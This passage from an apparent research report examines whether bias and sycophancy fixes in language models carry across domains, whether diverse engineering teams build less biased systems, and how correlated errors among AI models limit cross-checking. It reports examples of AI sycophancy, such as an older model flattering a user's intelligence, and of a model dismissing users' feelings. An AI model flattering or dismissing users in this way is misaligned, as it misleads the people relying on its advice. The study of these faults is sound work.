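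Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three standard measures. On the same measures in the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine cases, fewer than the three expected by chance. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a developer who had tested the bedtime stories would have learned little about the English exercises. The study covered only seven models and one type of bias, but it suggests that developers need to test each important use separately.

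A test can also cover many biases but few areas of life. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases on 20 models, and found every bias in at least some of the models. To test for anchoring, which is being swayed by whatever number comes up first, they asked a model how much of a budget to spend on a promotion. In one version, they first asked whether it would spend more than 87%. All 200 scenarios were about management, although they covered 25 industry groups. Itzhak and colleagues later tested 32 biases, while Pulipaka and colleagues' test covers one main bias across six areas of life. A test of many biases across many areas would show whether, for example, a model that resists anchoring in a budget also resists it in a question about medication.

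### What happened after training on relationship advice

Anthropic used its findings to train two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The company identified the kinds of user pushback that had led to sycophantic replies, such as users criticising Claude's first assessment or giving large amounts of one-sided detail. It then built artificial relationship scenarios around these patterns. For each scenario, the model in training wrote two replies, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles.

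Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new models part of each conversation as though they had written the earlier replies. Models tend to stay consistent within a conversation, so this stress test measured whether they could change course after a sycophantic start. It did not measure how often they would be sycophantic in ordinary use.

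In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across all personal guidance. In one example outside relationships, a user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing. An older model gave a very flattering answer, while Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the relationship training improved advice in other domains. Anthropic says that many things change between models and makes no causal claim about the new training data. The figure for all guidance includes relationship conversations, so it doesn't show how much the other domains improved. The choice of conversations may also have favoured the new models, because it concentrated on cases that older models had handled badly.

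If the relationship training did cause the wider improvement, that would suggest a developer can sometimes fix a general habit by working on the domain where it is most obvious. It would not show that training in many domains works better.

### Does a reduction in bias carry over?

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether correcting a model's bias still helps after further training. They studied programs that detect hate speech and wrongly flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". They reduced this bias in a model, then trained it on new examples without any correction. The model scored 10.0 on one measure of unequal false alarms, compared with 17.7 for a model trained without correction in both rounds. Correcting the bias directly during training on the new examples lowered the score to 4.8,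 so the earlier correction lasted only in part. Results were also mostly positive when the second task or source of text was different.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) trained image-recognition models on several domains and measured their accuracy, rather than bias, on one they had not seen. None of eight specialised methods beat ordinary training on the combined data by more than about one percentage point on average.

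Accuracy also depended on which domain was new. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training on three of the kinds gave 98% accuracy when the fourth was photographs, but only 78% when it was cartoons. Good results in several domains therefore do not guarantee good results in a new one. The study did not compare training on many domains with training on few, so it does not show that variety is useless.

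Another difficulty is that the right response can depend on the domain. Deferring to the user's preference is usually reasonable when they are choosing a hobby, but can be dangerous when they are choosing a dose of medicine. A model that learned to defer less in every domain would give better advice about medicine but might give worse advice about hobbies.

Recent studies of social bias in language models have reached different conclusions. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four corrections on ten small models, each time targeting stereotypes about gender, race, religion or professions. It used a score that combines lack of bias with the ability to recognise a sensible sentence. The score for the targeted stereotypes improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other stereotypes worsened significantly in 31.5%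 of checks. Because the score covers both bias and language ability, some of the worsening may be a loss of language ability rather than an increase in bias.

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, had more success by teaching models procedures that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as recognising a stereotype, considering why it may be wrong and replacing it with a fairer judgement. Training on examples about gender alone also reduced bias for other characteristics, by up to 14.8%.

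The results may differ because a procedure for questioning assumptions can apply to any group, while three of the four corrections that Chand and colleagues tested targeted particular associations inside a model or in its output. But the studies also used different models and measures. Both relied on standard bias tests, from which Lum and colleagues could learn little about realistic tasks, and Raj and colleagues did not test conversations. Extending a correction from gender to religion is also different from extending it from career advice to health advice.

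Other studies test whether improvements survive a change of wording, dataset or format:

- *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that removing selected parts of a model made it less likely to change its answers under pressure from users. The improvement held for new questions, a new dataset and other kinds of pressure, with little effect on general abilities.
- In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), the best method for producing training examples led to better results on unfamiliar tests than the alternatives did, but accuracy on those tests was still only 36.2%.
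- *Open-DeBias* (2025) found that a correction learned from multiple-choice questions also reduced bias in other formats, in two small models.
- *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that even the best written instructions against bias did not work consistently across models and groups of people.

Reducing one fault can also worsen another that a narrow test would miss. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed eight models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell in all of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 7.4% of the scenarios designed to test for it, down from 64.4%. But in the scenarios about users' feelings, the share of conversations in which it ignored, distorted or dismissed what the user had said rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. An instruction that also asked for warmth reduced sycophancy to 24.9% without making the model colder. However, the researchers had tuned that instruction to their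 own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test training across domains directly by starting with three copies of the same model and keeping one domain, such as money, out of the training data.

| Copy | Extra training against sycophancy | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Advice about money |
| B | 6,000 conversations about relationships | Advice about money |
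| C | 1,200 conversations from each of five domains, none about money | Advice about money |

If B did better than A, the training would have carried over to a new domain. B and C had the same amount of training, so if C did better than B, the difference would be due to variety. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with other domains left out, since money might be an unusually easy or hard domain.

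The test would need about 900 separate conversations for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sycophancy from 20% to 15%. People from outside the company should grade the replies without knowing which copy wrote them, and check for coldness and for errors about money. Ideally, some users would make real decisions before and after the advice, because less flattering replies do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

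Adding more domains would not help if the graders of the training conversations preferred agreeable answers in every domain, just as adding more labelled cases could not correct the nurses' bias.

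## Do more diverse research teams build less biased systems?

A team whose members make different mistakes can build a more accurate system, because some of the mistakes cancel out. This does not make the system less biased if everyone works from the same skewed data or towards the same badly chosen target. In one large experiment, combining men's and women's predictions reduced error, but there was no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code.

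### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicted people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. Most of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. The people in the data had taken a standardised test, so the researchers knew their actual scores. The researchers also gave the programs pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, to see whether gender changed the predictions.

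The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | Baseline for the other groups |
| Representative | None | Less biased predictions |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they varied less, not because they were less biased |
| Biased | The reminder and a short guide to correcting a skewed sample | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those who got only the reminder |

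When they registered the experiment for *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) described the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" that selected people in a way skewed against women. For example, if most of the women in a sample are weak at maths, a program that fits the sample well will underestimate other women's maths ability. Most of the bias in the engineers' predictions came from the data.

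About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting in more effort. Those with representative data worked longer and responded more to rewards, which the researchers also varied at random. Extra work probably seemed more worthwhile when the data were good enough for it to improve the results. A company that urges its engineers to try harder but gives them poor data may therefore see little improvement.

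Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. They also found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased code if they showed weaker stereotypes about gender and careers on an implicit association test, the timed sorting task also used in the hiring experiment. But engineers from the same demographic group, particularly those of the same gender, were more likely to make similar prediction errors, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions gave a more accurate result than averaging two men's.

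The evidence on minorities is limited because only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, around 20 people, or five in each experimental group. About 29% were women, which allows a better test. But the published summary does not give the size of the differences, so it is hard to tell how large a difference the experiment could have missed.

The experiment also left out some of the decisions where an engineer's background might matter most. The researchers had already chosen what to predict and which data to provide, so an engineer who thought a maths test was a poor way to judge job applicants could not replace it. A real team might also have asked whether to build the system at all. Each engineer worked alone, and the researchers formed the mixed "teams" by combining predictions afterwards, so the results don't show what happens when people have to agree on a single design.

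Findings like these can easily be misread as a claim about prejudiced engineers, as VentureBeat's report on the experiment shows. The article's web address still refers to white men, but a note says that VentureBeat changed the headline and text to correct a misinterpretation of the findings. The researchers' summary does not single out white men and reports no evidence that men wrote more biased code than women. The corrected article still concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases". The summary supports this for prediction errors in general, but not for bias in the sense of a lean in one direction.

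### Which errors a mixed team can cancel

A short formula shows why a mixed team can be more accurate without being less biased. Suppose two engineers' predictions share a bias b, and each engineer also makes individual errors that average out to zero. The individual errors have variance s² (their average squared size) and correlation r. If the engineers average their predictions, the mean squared error is

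b² + s²(1 + r)/2

If their individual errors are identical, r is 1 and averaging achieves nothing. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and averaging halves the second term. For n engineers, the formula becomes

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The table uses invented values, with s² = 1 and b = 0.5.

| Predictions averaged | Error from individual mistakes | Error from shared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
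| One engineer | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Two engineers, r = 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Two engineers, r = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Ten engineers, r = 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| Ten engineers, r = 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Two engineers who make different mistakes do better than ten who make similar ones. But adding engineers doesn't reduce the bias they all share, which makes up 20% of the total error with one engineer and 35% with ten dissimilar ones. If the engineers all learn from the nurses who send too few patients to a doctor, their averaged system will also send too few, and will do so more consistently.

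A mixed team could reduce bias if its members' biases cancelled out, as with raters who err in opposite directions. This might happen when the bias comes from the engineers' own assumptions, but it is much less likely when the bias comes from data they all use, as most of it did in the experiment.

The formula also assumes the engineers are equally accurate. Suppose a company has one good engineer and can add either an equally good one with similar errors (r = 0.8) or a less accurate one with different errors (r = 0.4). By the same arithmetic, the less accurate engineer is the better choice as long as their typical error is no more than about 26% larger than the other candidate's.

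### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) make a stronger theoretical claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They argue that a randomly chosen team can do better than a team of the best individuals, because the best performers tend to approach a problem in similar ways and so get stuck in the same places.

Their best-known evidence is a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). It uses a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100, where a higher point is a better answer to some question. Each problem solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, and moves forward by one of them whenever that leads to a higher point. When one solver can't improve on the current point, the next continues from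 there, until nobody in the group can find a higher one.

Groups of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best individuals. The random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best solvers did worse because they shared many of the same step lengths, as Grim and colleagues' lists of the best solvers for several circles show. On one circle, all nine had the step lengths 4 and 12, and together they could try only five of the 12 possible lengths. Nine random solvers would cover about 11 on average.

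Hong and Page also offered a theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised it for doing little more than restating its assumptions. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, that all the solvers together always do, and that several copies of one solver do no better than one copy. It then compares two groups picked from a very large number of copies of these solvers.

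Thompson's example has six different solvers. A random group of 50 almost certainly includes at least one copy of each, so it finds the answer. A group of the "best" 50 out of 10,000 almost certainly consists of 50 copies of the top solver, which sometimes fails. This is true but has almost no bearing on hiring, because 50 real people would not all do exactly the same thing. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) similarly objects that the theorem in effect compares a diverse group with the single best solver.

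Thompson's criticism of the simulation is less convincing. She found that groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than a typical random group, and concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the random groups' success. But the score, which she took from Hong and Page, counts a solver with step lengths 1, 2, 3 and one with 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both can make the same moves. In one of her runs, the random group had a diversity score of 131 and the best performers 120, out of a possible 135, yet the random group could try 19 of the 20 step lengths allowed in that version and the best performers only 10. Grim and colleagues also report that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

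A bigger problem is that the heights in the simulation are completely random, so being good at one problem doesn't help with the next, and the "best" solvers are just lucky. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar heights, skill carried over between problems, and groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups. The result also depended on how the group worked together and how many methods were available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't reliably show when.

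The type of task probably matters too. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimating quantities, while ability mattered more for hard technical problems. Averaging helped in the engineers' experiment, which fits this pattern because predicting maths scores is an estimation task. Finding a fault in a system's code may be closer to a hard technical problem, where diversity mattered less than ability.

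In both the simulation and the theorem, "diversity" means a variety of search methods, which may or may not come with a variety of backgrounds. Neither includes gender or ethnicity. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that confusing different kinds of diversity leads to unjustified conclusions. A company may also have good reasons other than accuracy to recruit more widely, such as fairness to applicants.

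The solvers in the simulation also agree on which solutions are better. For a team building an advice system, what counts as better is often in dispute. Engineers who all want to predict medical costs may find a better way to do it if they think differently from one another, but the simulation can't show whether they would notice that cost is a poor measure of need.

### Do researchers' opinions affect their results?

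A team's political views could affect its systems even when its data are sound. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for this effect in an earlier experiment with social scientists. In that experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, they said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

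The teams produced 1,253 estimates, from strongly negative to strongly positive. On average, teams that favoured immigration found slightly positive effects on support for social programmes (0.014), and teams that opposed it found slightly negative ones (−0.019). This gap of 0.033 grew to 0.085 once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, experience, skills and academic disciplines. The adjusted gap is about two thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates.

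Five design decisions accounted for about 68% of the adjusted gap. They included whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly migration, and which countries to include. No single choice mattered much, but certain combinations pushed the results in one direction. Other participants reviewed each design without seeing its results, and rated teams with moderate views higher than those at either extreme. Reviewers may simply prefer conventional designs, so the higher ratings don't prove that the moderate teams were right.

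The link with ideology may not be reliable. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but argue that a coding error effectively excluded four teams whose 80 estimates contradicted the theory. When they included those teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The dispute is about how to adjust for discipline. The adjustment compares teams with others in the same disciplinary category, so it effectively excludes any team that is alone in its category.

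The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes a further check by the critics, in which 81 of 84 reasonable versions of the analysis showed no significant effect. Borjas and Breznau had found an effect in 88% of their own 883 versions, using a looser threshold for significance. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), they say there was no coding error and stand by their conclusions.

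An effect that depends so heavily on one adjustment is weak evidence, particularly as only nine teams opposed immigration and nobody assigned researchers their views at random. But the dispute does not affect the finding that competent teams reached very different answers from the same data. A company could therefore have two teams build the same system separately and then examine the cases where the results differ. This would show which design decisions matter without the company needing to know anyone's politics.

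### Do good intentions lead to less biased systems?

Programmers' attitudes are easier to change than their backgrounds. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) randomly assigned 263 US programmers to read one of two short texts. One said that leading experts see a programmer's job as technical and leave fairness to others. The other said that experts also hold programmers responsible for reducing bias. Participants then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups".

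People who read that they were responsible had stronger intentions to correct bias (5.36 versus 4.72 on a seven-point scale). The text had the most effect on people who were less in favour of equality between social groups. Those who favoured it more had strong intentions whichever text they read.

This is weak evidence about actual systems. The survey took about five minutes, and the programmers wrote no code. They also read what experts think just before saying what they themselves would do, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

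The engineers' experiment suggests that knowing how to correct a skewed sample matters more than wanting to. A reminder about bias made programs more accurate but did little to reduce the bias itself. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce it. Women in the experiment did not write measurably less biased code than men, although women in the survey were more in favour of equality between groups. The two studies involved different people, but both results would make sense if most programmers of either sex want to avoid bias and few know how.

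### Who is present and who can change a decision

Adding people with other kinds of knowledge may reduce bias more than adding engineers from other backgrounds. A nurse might notice that medical cost is a poor measure of need, and a patient might notice that the advice only works for people who can take time off work. Román Almánzar and colleagues encourage companies to build teams from several disciplines, though their experiment did not test whether such teams do better.

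Suppose a team has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw in its target, and a tester from the community that will use the system would independently have a 60% chance. Adding the tester raises the chance that someone notices the flaw to 68%. This helps only if the company then fixes the flaw, which depends on how often it acts on what people report.

| Team | Chance of a fix if the company acts on 10% of reports | Chance of a fix if it acts on 50% |
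|---|---|---|
| Original team | 2% | 10% |
| Original team and the tester | 6.8% | 34% |

With these invented numbers, listening more to the original team (10%) helps more than adding a tester whom the company usually ignores (6.8%). Doing both works far better than either alone. A company that reports only the make-up of its teams doesn't show how often it acts on their concerns.

Outsiders prompted changes to the face-analysis programs and to the health algorithm that predicted costs. In both cases, they had measurements that were hard to dismiss, and the companies were willing to act. The cases don't show whether the outsiders' backgrounds mattered.

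Consulting the people affected also has limits. One person can't speak for a whole community, and people can misjudge their own culture, as the 12-country study of decision-making suggests. A single tester from a community may be good at spotting factual errors, such as advice to use a clinic that doesn't exist there, but a poor guide to what others there want.

An experiment could measure the effect of including a community tester separately from the effect of giving that tester power. Researchers could give teams the same flawed target and randomly assign them to work without a community tester, with one who can only comment, or with one who can delay the launch until the team responds. They could then compare how often the teams changed the target and whether the new target was better.

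### Can several AI models supply the missing variety?

Asking several AI models can substitute for a diverse team only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that they often make the same ones. In one set of multiple-choice tests with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

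Models from the same company, or built on the same underlying design, made errors that were more alike. But models from different companies can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also made errors that were more alike, even when they came from different companies.

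Part of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers are nearly right, so good models could choose them independently. If the answer key has mistakes, accurate models would also agree on correct answers that it marks as wrong. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. By the averaging formula, adding a second such model reduces the error from individual mistakes by only about 18%, using 20 models reduces it by about 33%, and no number of them could reduce it by more than 35%. The true limit may be somewhat higher, since any mistakes in the human ratings would make the models' errors look more alike than they are. Averaging would also not remove any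 bias that all the models share.

The researchers then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used a random mix of models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. But if the models share a bias against a group, members of that group can't escape it by applying to another employer.

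In a version of the simulation with human ratings of the applicants, employers were worst at hiring the best people when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They were most successful when each used a different company's latest model, even though those models had more similar errors than a random mix. The latest models' accuracy outweighed the loss of variety, much as expertise can outweigh diversity in the simulations of problem solvers.

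AI models that make similar errors are also less useful for checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company.

A developer can measure this problem before relying on a second model. Suppose two models each give the wrong yes-or-no advice in 200 of 1,000 cases that doctors have checked. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about 40 cases, so comparing their advice would flag about 160 of the first model's 200 errors. If both are wrong in 140 cases, the comparison would flag only 60. As with the nurses' labels, this check needs an outside standard, such as the doctors' findings.
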